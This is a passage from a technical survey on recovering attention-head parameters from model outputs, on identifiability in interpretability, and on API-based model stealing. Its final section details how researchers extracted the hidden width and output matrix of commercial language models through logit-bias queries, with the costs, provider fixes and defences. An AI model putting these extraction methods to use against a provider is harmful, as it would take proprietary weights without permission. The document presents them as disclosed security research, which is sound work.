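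(d/ε_v²) log(d²/δ) + d² log(d/(ε_W μ)), where ε_v = ε_W μ³/(40Bd).

The first term, the number of queries needed to estimate v, is far larger than the second. For the same example values as before, ε_v is about 4 × 10⁻¹², so d/ε_v² is about 4 × 10²⁴. The second term is about 45,000, leaving out constants. Because v has length one and all its entries are at least μ, μ can't exceed 1/√d, and the first term therefore grows at least as fast as d⁶.

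Using bisection for v too would greatly reduce the number of queries it needs. On the one-token input e_j − te_i, the output is v_j − tv_i, which changes sign at t = v_j/v_i. Reaching the accuracy the example requires would take about 50 queries per coordinate, or roughly 3,200 for the whole vector. W would then need most of the queries, at roughly 43 per entry and 176,000 in all. This replacement is a simple derivation that isn't part of the published theorem, but it shows that the huge first term comes from random sampling rather than the yes-or-no answers.

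A deterministic learner that receives n yes-or-no answers can return at most 2ⁿ different matrices. Comparing volumes shows that it needs at least (B/ε_W)^(d²) different matrices to come within ε_W of every matrix with ‖W‖ ≤ B. It therefore needs at least d² log₂(B/ε_W) queries, or about 27,000 in the example.

### Does low rank still help?

Nobody has yet shown that low rank reduces the number of queries from order d² to order rd when an attention head's outputs are noisy. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove their low-rank theorem only for exact outputs, and their theorem for noisy outputs uses d² + d queries regardless of rank. Kim and Kim's low-rank result for several heads also assumes exact outputs.

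Cai and Zhang's guarantee for noisy measurements doesn't apply directly, because the noise affects the head's output and not aᵀWb itself. With Gaussian a and b, aᵀWb has standard deviation ‖W‖, so many scores would fall where the sigmoid is almost flat. Scaling a and b down would make this less common, but aᵀv would still sometimes be close to zero, and dividing by it would produce occasional very large errors. If the learner discarded those probes, the rest would no longer be Gaussian. Bhattamishra and colleagues' noise model also allows errors that aren't random.

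Low rank can reduce the error even when it doesn't reduce the number of queries. Suppose the learner measures all d² entries with independent errors of equal variance, then keeps only the r largest singular values of the measured matrix. If the singular values of W are much larger than the noise, about r(2d − r)/d² of the squared error remains. At width 4,096 and head dimension 128, that is about a sixteenth, so the error falls to about a quarter of its original size. Errors chosen by an adversary may not shrink at all, since they could form a low-rank matrix.

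Low rank should also reduce the number of membership queries needed. If general vectors a and b replace e_i and e_j in the bisection, the learner obtains aᵀWb to any desired accuracy, provided aᵀv and bᵀv are not zero. The column-and-row scheme then needs r(2d − r) bisections instead of d². It may magnify errors, but each extra query halves the error in a measurement, so 20 extra queries per measurement offset a millionfold magnification. The estimate of v must also improve, and bisection can do that with a similar number of queries. This argument relies on every yes-or-no answer being correct.

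### Nearly equal heads

With several heads, the learner has to separate the heads before it can find their parameters. Suppose two heads have ρ = 1 and ρ = 1.01, where ρ is the attention that the first token receives relative to one copy of the repeated token. Interpolation should return the polynomial

z² + 2.01z + 1.01,

whose zeros are −1 and −1.01. If noise raises the last coefficient by only 0.0001, the polynomial has no real zeros, so it no longer corresponds to any pair of heads.

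Kim and Kim prove that if the error τ in the outputs is below a certain threshold, the error in the recovered parameters is at most Cτ. Both C and the threshold depend on the layer and on the learner's query directions. Their formula for C includes the factor (2/g)ᴴ⁻¹, where H is the number of heads and g is the smallest gap between the ρ values of two heads on the same query. For g = 0.1, this factor is 20 for two heads and about 1.3 billion for eight. Cτ is an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller.

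No algorithm can have a constant C that works for every layer, even if all the heads are distinct. Kim and Kim prove this with two layers of width one, where W and v are single numbers:

- The first layer has heads with (W, v) equal to (0, 1) and (δ, −1).
- The second layer has heads with (W, v) equal to (1, 1) and (1 + δ, −1).

The two heads in each layer almost cancel. If all tokens lie between −1 and 1, both layers' outputs lie between −δ and δ. With δ = 10⁻⁹, errors of at most 10⁻⁹ could turn every output of either layer into zero. The learner would then return the same answer for both layers, although their parameters differ by 1, so its parameter error would be at least 0.5 for one of them. That is at least 500 million times the output error, and a smaller δ makes this ratio as large as we like.

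Longer tokens enlarge the outputs but don't remove this limit, because for any deterministic learner with a bounded number of queries, some smaller δ makes the outputs negligible again. On short tokens, however, the two layers' outputs differ by at most 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a learner who only wants an approximate copy on such tokens could use either layer.

### Yes-or-no answers from several heads

Kim and Kim extend the bisection method to several heads. The learner submits b/t + ta followed by m copies of b/t. Changing t leaves every head's score difference at aᵀW_hb, and the output is

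bᵀS/t + tR(m), where S = v₁ + ... + v_H

and R(m) is the sum of fractions from the exact algorithm. If bᵀS and R(m) have opposite signs, the output changes sign at t² = −bᵀS/R(m). Since the learner can find the direction of S from one-token queries, this gives R(m) up to the unknown length of S. Interpolation then separates the heads as before.

The theorem requires the learner to know in advance how strongly the layer magnifies errors, and Kim and Kim don't claim that membership queries can reveal this. It also requires S to be non-zero. They show that recovery can be impossible when S is zero, using two heads of width one with value vectors 1 and −1 and score parameters w₁ < w₂. When the last token is positive, a larger score parameter gives more attention to larger tokens, so unless all the tokens are equal, the second head's average is larger and the output is negative. When the last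 token is negative, the output is positive. The learner can therefore find out which score parameter is larger but nothing else about either one, however many queries it makes.

### How many digits several heads require

Kim and Kim tested their algorithm on 800 randomly generated layers, 100 of each size. They drew every entry of W_h and v_h from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/d. With outputs and calculations carried to 180 digits, the algorithm recovered every head in every layer with an error below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The largest layers had width 128 and eight heads, and each took 524,273 queries to recover 132,096 numbers.

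At width 128, the median error in these runs was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴⁹ with four heads and 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ with eight, so the algorithm lost roughly 31 and 66 of the 180 digits, respectively. Both losses exceed the roughly 16 digits that a 64-bit floating-point number holds.

In a second experiment, Kim and Kim rounded the outputs to 64-bit floating-point numbers but kept 180 digits in their own calculations. They counted a run as successful if it returned all the heads with an error below 0.01. They also tried a version that uses 2d − 2 more queries to measure all the one-token outputs directly instead of calculating most of them from the estimated value vectors.

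| Width d | Heads H | Queries | Successes out of 100 | Queries, extended version | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 69 | 99 | 73 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 137 | 1 | 141 | 31 |
| 3 | 8 | 273 | 0 | 277 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 1,017 | 0 | 1,031 | 0 |

With 180-digit outputs, both versions succeeded on all these layers, so rounding the outputs caused the failures. The extended version did better at width 3 with four heads because errors in the value vectors no longer affected later steps. Four more queries raised the number of successes from 1 to 31.

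Kim and Kim also added artificial noise to the outputs of 30 smaller layers. When the noise was small enough, the error in the parameters was proportional to it, as their theorem predicts. The median ratio of parameter error to noise was about 7 × 10⁶ at width 3 with two heads, 5 × 10¹¹ at width 3 with three heads and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ at width 4 with four heads. If rounding adds an error of 10⁻¹⁶, these ratios would give parameter errors of about 10⁻⁹, 0.00005 and 0.13. The last is well above the 0.01 limit for success, which is consistent with the failures with four heads.

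The choice of queries may partly explain the failures. Kim and Kim used vectors a and b with lengths between 1 and 2 for every layer. With their random weights, the scores shrink as the width grows, and at width 128 they are typically a few tenths. The values of ρ are then all close to 1, which makes the heads hard to separate. Longer vectors would spread these values out, but the learner would also have to vary the number of copies more widely, because a head with ρ = 1,000 gives nearly all its attention to the first token whether there is one copy or sixteen. These experiments did not test such a design.

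Wang and colleagues recovered a layer of width 8 with six heads to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which seems at first to contradict these failures. They describe this in their abstract as a test "under finite precision", but don't specify there how many digits of each output the algorithm received.

How the two results compare depends on that precision. Rounding a number just below 1 to 64 bits can change it by 2⁻⁵⁴, so an algorithm could reach an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹ from such outputs only if it magnified errors by no more than about eight times. Kim and Kim's algorithm magnified errors by about 10¹⁵ with four heads, so it would need outputs with about 30 correct digits to reach that accuracy, and probably more with six heads. Wang and colleagues may therefore have used outputs more precise than 64 bits. If so, the two results agree, because Kim and Kim's algorithm also succeeds with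 enough digits.

If Wang and colleagues did use 64-bit outputs, their algorithm would be far more stable than Kim and Kim's, but the results still wouldn't contradict each other. The failures come from one algorithm with one choice of queries, and the proof that no uniform bound exists relies on nearly equal heads, which a randomly generated layer may not have. The number of digits in the outputs doesn't rule out a better method either. A layer with width 8 and six heads has 432 unknown numbers, and finding each to 51 bits requires about 22,000 bits. The 1,525 outputs that Kim and Kim's algorithm would request for this layer contain up to 81,000 significant bits when rounded to 64-bit numbers.

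## Interpreting attention weights and head parameters

Noise and rounding limit outsiders, who have to infer a model's parameters from its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability already have the parameters and try to work out what the model does with them. Identifiability still matters to them, because if two sets of internal values always produce the same outputs, an explanation that relies on the difference between them doesn't explain the outputs.

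### Different attention weights, same output

People often treat attention weights as a measure of how much each token matters to a prediction. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) questioned this practice in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They call the attention weights for an input identifiable if the head's output on that input determines them, and they proved that the weights are not identifiable on long inputs.

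Three tokens with the one-dimensional values 0, 1 and 2 are enough to show why. The attention weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give the output 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. Both sets of weights are positive and add up to one. The middle token can have any weight between 0 and 1, as long as the other two tokens share the rest equally. An output of 1 therefore doesn't show whether the head attends almost entirely to the middle token or almost entirely to the others.

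In general, a head with attention weights p₁, ..., p_N returns

p₁Ux₁ + ... + p_NUx_N,

where U is the value-output product, of rank at most r. The vectors Uxᵢ lie in a space of at most r dimensions, so they are linearly dependent whenever N is greater than r. Some changes to the weights then leave the output as it was. The changes must also add up to zero, which is one more equation, so Brunner and colleagues need N > r + 1 to be sure that alternatives exist. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough change keeps them all positive. For a head of dimension 64, the argument applies to every input of 66 tokens or more.

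### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect. They split the weights into two perpendicular parts. One part contributes nothing to the output, because its combination of the vectors Uxᵢ is zero. They call the other part effective attention. In the example,

(0.2, 0.6, 0.2) = (0.2, 0.4, −0.2) + (0, 0.2, 0.4).

The first vector on the right contributes 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the effective attention is (0, 0.2, 0.4). The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) have the same effective attention. Effective attention doesn't add up to one here, and in other examples it has negative entries.

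They then compared the two kinds of attention in BERT-Base, a language model with 144 heads of dimension 64, on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. On inputs shorter than 64 tokens the two were identical, as the theory predicts. On longer inputs their correlation fell as the length grew. BERT places a separator token after each segment of text, and the heads in its middle layers give this token much of their attention. This peak and another at punctuation marks in the last layers both disappeared from the effective attention.

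In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) repeated the comparison on five language tasks. They looked for attention patterns in which most tokens attend to the same few tokens, usually separators. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, these patterns made up 27.9 per cent of the ordinary attention matrices but only 11.5 per cent of the effective ones. On all but one task, the separator no longer dominated the final layer when they used effective attention. The classification token at the start of each input kept its weight, although it had lost weight in the single example that Brunner and colleagues examined closely.

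We can calculate effective attention from the head's output and the vectors Uxᵢ, without knowing the attention weights. It is the list of coefficients with the smallest Euclidean norm that combines those vectors into that output. In the example, the output 1 and the values (0, 1, 2) give (0, 1, 2)/5 = (0, 0.2, 0.4). Effective attention therefore contains no information about how softmax distributed the attention beyond what the output and those vectors already provide.

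Effective attention also depends on where zero is set for the values. Subtracting 1 from every value gives (−1, 0, 1) and lowers the output by 1 whatever the weights are, but it changes the effective attention from (0, 0.2, 0.4) to zero for every token.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, avoid this second problem by removing only changes that add up to zero. In the example, their version, efficient attention, is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for either choice of zero. Efficient attention can have negative entries, although they claim to prove that it can't. With values (0, 1, 10) and attention weights (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), it is about (−0.038, 0.063, 0.975).

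Neither version accounts for the size of a token's contribution. Suppose two tokens have the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 0.001) and the attention weights 0.1 and 0.9. The value vectors are linearly independent, so effective attention equals ordinary attention and gives the second token a weight of 0.9. But the first token contributes a vector of length 0.1 to the output, and the second contributes one of length only 0.0009. Sun and Marasović suggest comparing effective attention with a measure based on these lengths. Earlier researchers used that measure to show that BERT's separators and punctuation marks contribute little.

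### Why W is still recoverable

Brunner and colleagues' non-uniqueness result concerns one output on one input, so it doesn't conflict with the algorithms that recover a head exactly by combining outputs on many inputs.

We can turn the three-token example into two complete heads. The tokens are e₁, e₂ and e₃, and both heads use the value vector v = (0, 1, 2). The only non-zero entry in each head's score matrix is W₂₃, which is ln 3 in the first head and −ln 2 in the second.

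| Input tokens | Attention weights, first head | Output | Attention weights, second head | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁, e₂, e₃ | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 1 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 1 |
| e₂, e₃ | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.25 | (0.333, 0.667) | 1.667 |

The head returns 1 on the three-token input whatever W₂₃ is, but without e₁, heads with different W₂₃ give different outputs. From the output 1.25, a learner who knows v can calculate that e₂ has weight 0.75, so W₂₃ = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3. The learner can then calculate the attention weights on the three-token input, which are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). A head's outputs on many inputs can therefore determine attention weights that its output on a single input does not.

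In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) found a gap in Brunner and colleagues' proof. The proof changes each token's attention weights separately and does not account for the limited rank of the score matrix. The alternative weights must come from some set of queries and keys, and r-dimensional queries and keys produce an N × N matrix of scores with rank at most r. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the proof suggests, though still often not unique.

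We can see how much the rank limit matters by counting parameters, though this count isn't in their paper. Suppose we see a head's output at all N tokens. The alternative weights typically form a family of N(N − r − 1) dimensions without the limit, and r(N − r − 1) with it. For r = 64, the limit reduces the number of dimensions from 8,064 to 4,032 with 128 tokens, and from 228,864 to 28,608 with 512 tokens. So low rank reduces the ambiguity here too, but doesn't remove it.

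An interpretability researcher can read both W and the attention weights directly, but the ambiguity still affects what they can conclude. On the three-token input, the middle token's high weight makes no difference to the output, since every other head of this form also returns 1, but on the two-token input the attention weights do affect the output. A researcher who claims that a head's attention explains its output therefore has to specify which inputs the claim covers.

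### Parameters that an explanation can use

Parameters apply to every input, but the entries of Q and K depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. A statement such as "the third coordinate of the query vector detects verbs" therefore describes the basis that training happened to reach, and an equivalent head could have a different third coordinate. Rotary encoding restricts the choice of basis but doesn't fully determine it.

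These arbitrary numbers can matter if a head is trained further. A training step changes Q by an amount that depends on K, so two equivalent heads will generally stop being equivalent after more training. But the difference between them is irrelevant to explaining what they do now.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analyse a head through its query-key and value-output products, which don't depend on the choice of basis inside the head. They build a query-key circuit from the first product and an output-value circuit from the second. The two circuits can be studied separately because the head's output is linear in the tokens once the attention weights are fixed.

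In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, multiplying these products by the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to predictions gives two tables for each head. The rows and columns of both tables correspond to tokens in the vocabulary. One table lists how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the other lists how attending to a token changes the next-token prediction.

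These tables are also safer to interpret than individual entries of W. Whole Transformers have a rotation symmetry, as Elhage and colleagues also point out. Applying a rotation R replaces W with RWRᵀ, which can change every entry, but the score xᵀWx′ between two actual tokens stays the same because their vectors rotate too.

Singular vectors are another possible basis for an explanation. The singular value decomposition writes W as

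W = σ₁u₁z₁ᵀ + ... + σ_ru_rz_rᵀ,

where the σ are the singular values, and the u and the z are two sets of perpendicular unit vectors. The score of a token x, seen from x′, is then a sum of r terms σ_k(u_kᵀx)(z_kᵀx′). Each term is large when x points along u_k and x′ along z_k. W determines every pair (u_k, z_k) whose singular value differs from the others, except that both signs may flip together. If several singular values are equal, W determines only the subspace that their vectors span.

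Singular vectors are also unreliable when their singular values are nearly equal. The matrices [2.01 0; 0 2] and [2 0.01; 0.01 2] differ by at most 0.01 in each entry, but the singular vectors of the first point along the axes and those of the second along the diagonals. An estimate of W recovered from slightly noisy outputs could therefore give almost the right value for every score and still have a singular vector that is off by 45 degrees. In this case the two-dimensional subspace spanned by the vectors is more reliable than either vector.

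| Quantity | Do outputs on all inputs determine it? |
|---|---|
| Entries of Q and K | No |
| Subspace spanned by the rows of Q | Yes, if W has rank r |
| W and U | Yes, for a single head with U ≠ 0 |
| Singular vectors of W | Up to sign, if the singular values differ |
| Attention weights on a given input | Yes, because W determines them |
| U for each of two heads with equal W | No, only the sum |

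*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares heads by the subspaces their weights span. These subspaces stay the same under a change of basis inside the head.

The last row of the table limits what we can say about individual heads. Heads with equal score matrices, which the canonical representation merges, have no separate roles in the layer's behaviour, but an experiment that removes one of them can suggest that they do. For example, if all heads have the same score matrix W, a layer whose two heads have value vectors (1, 2) and (3, 0) is equivalent to one whose heads both have (2, 1). But if we remove the first head from each layer and submit the single token (0, 1), the first layer returns 0 and the second returns 1. The result depends on how training split the sum of the value vectors between the heads, which doesn't affect the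 intact layer.

### Decomposing the heads of trained models

Several recent methods look for meaningful parts inside W and U. Many assume that singular vectors line up with features, the directions a model uses to represent concepts. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when this is true. They trained a small model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. Its head had to attend from one token to another when the first token contained one particular feature and the second contained another. After training, the head's pair of singular vectors with the largest singular value matched these two features.

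They also proved that when a head is trained to respond to a single pair of features, its singular vector for the attending token is proportional to Σ⁻¹f, where f is that token's feature in the pair and Σ is the sum of ggᵀ over all features g that can appear in that token. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector is proportional to f.

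Otherwise the two can differ considerably. Suppose the only features are f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Then Σ = [2 1; 1 1], and Σ⁻¹f = (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from f. This direction suits the head's task because its dot product is 1 with f and 0 with g, but it isn't a feature. Multiplying it by Σ gives f back. So even a researcher who knows W exactly may need to know which features reach the head to interpret a singular vector.

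We have no list of a real model's features, so Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly. If singular vectors match features, a few of the r terms should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. They examined heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M that help determine which of two names completes a sentence. In Pythia, one to four terms were typically enough. This sparsity increased during training and disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values.

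The count of one to four is not a very strict measure of sparsity, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. If the terms are 5, −2 and −2, for example, the total is 1 and the count is one, although the other two terms are not small. The rotation test is better evidence because it uses a different measure of sparsity. Franco and colleagues leave the direct examination of features in real models to other studies.

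These results also suggest a risk in recovering W only approximately. In several Pythia heads, the terms that contributed most belonged to some of the smallest singular values. An approximation that keeps only the large singular values can have a small overall error and still omit the directions that matter for a particular behaviour.

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the singular vectors of both products. They treat a head as a channel that passes information between two tokens only if the tokens match its query-key directions and the source token also matches a value-output direction. They then apply automated feature-labelling methods to the singular vectors to describe heads without first choosing a task. Unless they say otherwise, their results are for Llama 3.2-1B, which uses rotary encoding. With rotary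 encoding, KᵀQ gives the attention scores only at distance zero, so its singular vectors can't fully describe how a head attends to earlier tokens.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, include the rotation and don't assume that each head is a separate unit. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. They trained the subcomponents so that only a few are necessary on any input and removing others has little effect, even if an adversary chooses which ones to remove.

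A subcomponent of the query matrix responds to one direction q in the attending token and writes a vector a_h into the query space of each head h. A subcomponent of the key matrix likewise has a direction k and vectors b_h. Together they add

(kᵀx) × (b_hᵀR_ta_h) × (qᵀx′)

to the score of token x, seen from a token x′ that is t positions later. The middle factor is a single number for each head and distance. The changes of basis that rotary encoding still allows alter a_h and b_h but not this number, so it is safe to interpret.

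In one attention layer, the method found 15 active query subcomponents and 48 active key subcomponents, all spread over several heads. One query subcomponent responds to forms of the verb "to be", and one key subcomponent responds to the word "it". Another query-key pair favours recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent of this pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. Several heads share the computation behind this behaviour, which the usual description of the layer would attribute to a single "previous-token head".

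This decomposition depends on the training text and the removal test as well as the weight matrix, whereas the singular value decomposition depends only on the matrix. It may use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and many such sums give the same matrix, so the text and the test are needed to choose among them. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the number of active subcomponents in the whole model stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they allowed the method up to eight times as many subcomponents in total as in the smallest run. This suggests that the result is stable, though only for one small model.

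### From unique to meaningful

A parameter can be identifiable without being meaningful. Kim and Kim's algorithm recovered layers with randomly generated weights. The score matrices of these layers are unique, but there is no reason to expect their directions to correspond to anything in language. Uniqueness only ensures that an explanation based on W doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of parameters.

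Knowing every weight doesn't make an explanation unique either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests this on feed-forward networks that compute simple Boolean functions and are small enough to list every candidate explanation. In all cases, several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and the same circuit had more than one interpretation. Some high-level algorithms also matched different subspaces of the network equally well. The weights were fixed and known, so this ambiguity comes from the standards for a good explanation, not from symmetries of the parameters.

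Larger models show the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected neuron groups in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting their activity to zero and replacing it with activity from another input, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) similarly argues that circuit-level evidence depends on which reasonable method is used.

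Researchers with the weights can test competing explanations in ways that a querier who knows only W can't. They can run the model on ordinary text, record the vectors that reach each head, and change those vectors to observe the effect. For example, with the score matrix [1 0; 0 10], scores appear to depend mainly on the second coordinate. If earlier layers always leave that coordinate close to zero, it has almost no effect in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues allow for this by giving less weight to directions in which the recorded vectors hardly vary. A querier could make the same measurements only after also recovering the earlier layers, which are needed to run a copy of the model up to that head.

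## Deployed language models and their low-dimensional outputs

Customers of a commercial language model send text and receive text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely next tokens. They can't see the model's hidden vectors or submit their own. Even so, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered a complete weight matrix from two of OpenAI's models for less than $20. They describe their attack as the first to extract precise, nontrivial information from a production language model. The matrix belongs to the output layer, not to an attention head, and its low rank is unrelated to the head dimension r.

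### Why the outputs reveal the width

After its last layer, a language model has a hidden vector g with d coordinates, where d is the model's width. It multiplies g by an output matrix E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The entries of Eg, called logits, are scores for the possible next tokens, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Meta's LLaMA 7B has width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its logit vectors have 32,000 entries but all lie in one subspace of 4,096 dimensions.

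Suppose for now that a customer can see all the logits. The customer sends many random prompts and puts the resulting logit vectors in the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = EH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors, so the rank of Q is at most d. The rank equals d if E and H both have rank d, which requires at least d prompts.

For example, let a model have width two, a vocabulary of four tokens, and E = [1 0; 0 1; 1 1; 1 −1]. If three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1), the customer sees the logits

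(1, 2, 3, −1), (3, 1, 4, 2) and (2, −1, 1, 3).

The third vector is the second minus the first, so the singular values of Q are 6.71, 3.87 and 0. Two of them are non-zero, so the width is two. If an error changes the last logit from 3 to 3.01, the third singular value becomes about 0.003, which is still more than a thousand times smaller than the second. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for the largest ratio between consecutive singular values instead of counting the non-zero ones.

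They first tested this on six open models, whose widths are public. For five of the models, the estimate was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has width 768 but was estimated at 757. All 768 dimensions show up at higher numerical precision, but about a dozen contribute so little to the model's outputs that the attack misses them.

### Which part of the output matrix remains unknown

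The same answers reveal E up to a change of basis. In the example, the first two logit vectors form the matrix

[1 3; 2 1; 3 4; −1 2] = E × [1 3; 2 1].

In general the customer obtains EG, where G is an unknown invertible d × d matrix. Carlini and colleagues compute EG from the singular value decomposition of Q, which is more precise because it uses all the answers.

No number of queries can determine G completely, because a model can use a different basis for its hidden vectors without changing its outputs. Most language models normalise the hidden vector just before the output layer, so only rotations and reflections of the basis are certain to leave the outputs unchanged. Specifying one of these takes about d²/2 numbers, whereas G has d². Carlini and colleagues show that it is possible in principle to reduce the unknowns to about d²/2, but their only efficient algorithm leaves d².

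*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains the difference geometrically. Normalised hidden vectors all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, and E maps the sphere to an ellipsoid. Fitting this ellipsoid to the logits determines E up to a rotation or reflection. On a toy model of width 64, the fit reached the limit of numerical precision. For real models it would take many queries, because the ellipsoid has d(d + 1)/2 unknown coefficients and each logit vector gives one equation. At width 2,048, the fit would need about 2.1 million vectors. Even if the customer already knew the subspace and needed only 2,048 logits from each vector, collecting them four at a time would take about 1.1 billion queries.

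### Getting logits from a commercial service

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. At the time, OpenAI's application programming interface (API) returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of any token they chose. A large enough bias could push an unlikely token into the top five.

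In the example, the first prompt gives the logits (1, 2, 3, −1), so the third token is the most likely. If the customer adds a bias of 5 to the fourth token's logit, the API returns log-probabilities of −0.44 for the fourth token and −1.44 for the third. Subtracting the bias from their difference of 1 gives −4, the true difference between the two logits. As with attention scores, the outputs reveal only differences. Each query compares four tokens with the most likely one. The customer repeats this until the logit vector is complete, then subtracts the mean so that vectors from different prompts are comparable.

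Finding the width takes only slightly more than d logits for each of slightly more than d prompts, or upwards of d²/4 queries. Recovering E requires logits for the whole vocabulary and therefore costs more. OpenAI gave permission to test five models, with these results:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering E | Typical error in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
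| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

The errors are those that remain after choosing the best G. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

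The output matrix is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million entries, roughly two per cent of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of recovering this matrix.

### How providers responded

The researchers notified the vulnerable services in December 2023. In a post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they report that Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities. Providers that had never offered a logit bias, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable.

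These limits mean the attack needs more queries, but they don't prevent it. With a logit bias alone, a customer can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and find the exact switching point by bisection, much as a learner with membership queries does. The best version of this method recovered logits to 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 23 bits and a quarter of a query per logit when log-probabilities were available.

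Carlini and colleagues proposed several other defences:

- Providers could remove the logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens. This would stop the attack, but customers also use the bias for legitimate purposes, such as keeping outputs to a required format.
- They could limit the number of biased queries for each prompt. They would then have to keep track of queries across all customers, because one attacker can open many accounts.
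- They could look for suspicious patterns of queries, although attackers have often evaded such detectors.
- They could append random numbers to the hidden vector and extra columns to E, so that the model appears wider than it is. With this method GPT-2 Small appeared to have width 1,024.
- They could add noise to the logits, which may make the model less useful.

A non-linear output layer would also work, at the price of a much larger model.

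Noise protects the output matrix better than it protects the width. Khilar added independent noise to the toy model's logits, whose typical size was one. The error in E grew in proportion to the noise. But even when the noise was as large as the logits, the biggest drop in the singular values still came after the 64th, so the width remained visible. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a more deliberate disturbance, modelled on the watermarks used to identify machine-written text, which is meant to spoil the estimate of the rank without making the model noticeably worse.

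### What services disclose in 2026

Some large services still return numerical scores. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose the top 20 logits, while vLLM, a popular program for running open models, can expose any number of them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that OpenAI's API still offers a logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. If that is accurate, customers could still recover other tokens' log-probabilities by bisection in mid-2025.

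The logit bias matters more than the number of tokens shown, because it lets a customer send the same prompt repeatedly and see different tokens each time. Without it, the customer gets only 20 numbers for each prompt, and each new prompt adds a hidden vector with thousands of unknown coordinates. The unknowns then grow faster than the equations, so the rank argument fails.

### Low rank over longer texts

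The output layer limits the rank only for the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found related low-rank structure over longer stretches of text. They build a matrix with one row for each opening text, called a history, and one column for each pair of a continuation, called a future, and a possible next token. The entry is the logit of that token after the history and the future, minus the mean logit over the vocabulary. A model has logit rank k if every matrix of this kind has rank at most k.

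Suppose, for example, that a model has two tokens, A and B, and stores a single number. The number starts at 1. It doubles after A and changes sign after B. The centred logit of A always equals the stored number, and that of B is its negative, so we need to list only the logits of A:

| History | No future | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The second row is −1/2 times the first, so the logit rank is one. Someone who knows this factor can predict the model's outputs after B by querying it only on texts that begin with A.

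A Transformer's architecture does not force this matrix to have low rank. The columns for any one future have rank at most d, but each added future could raise the rank of the whole matrix. Golowich and colleagues therefore measured the singular values in OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 histories and as many futures. The i-th singular value fell roughly as i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most matrices and 0.536 for OLMo-7b. The exponent stayed nearly the same as the matrices grew.

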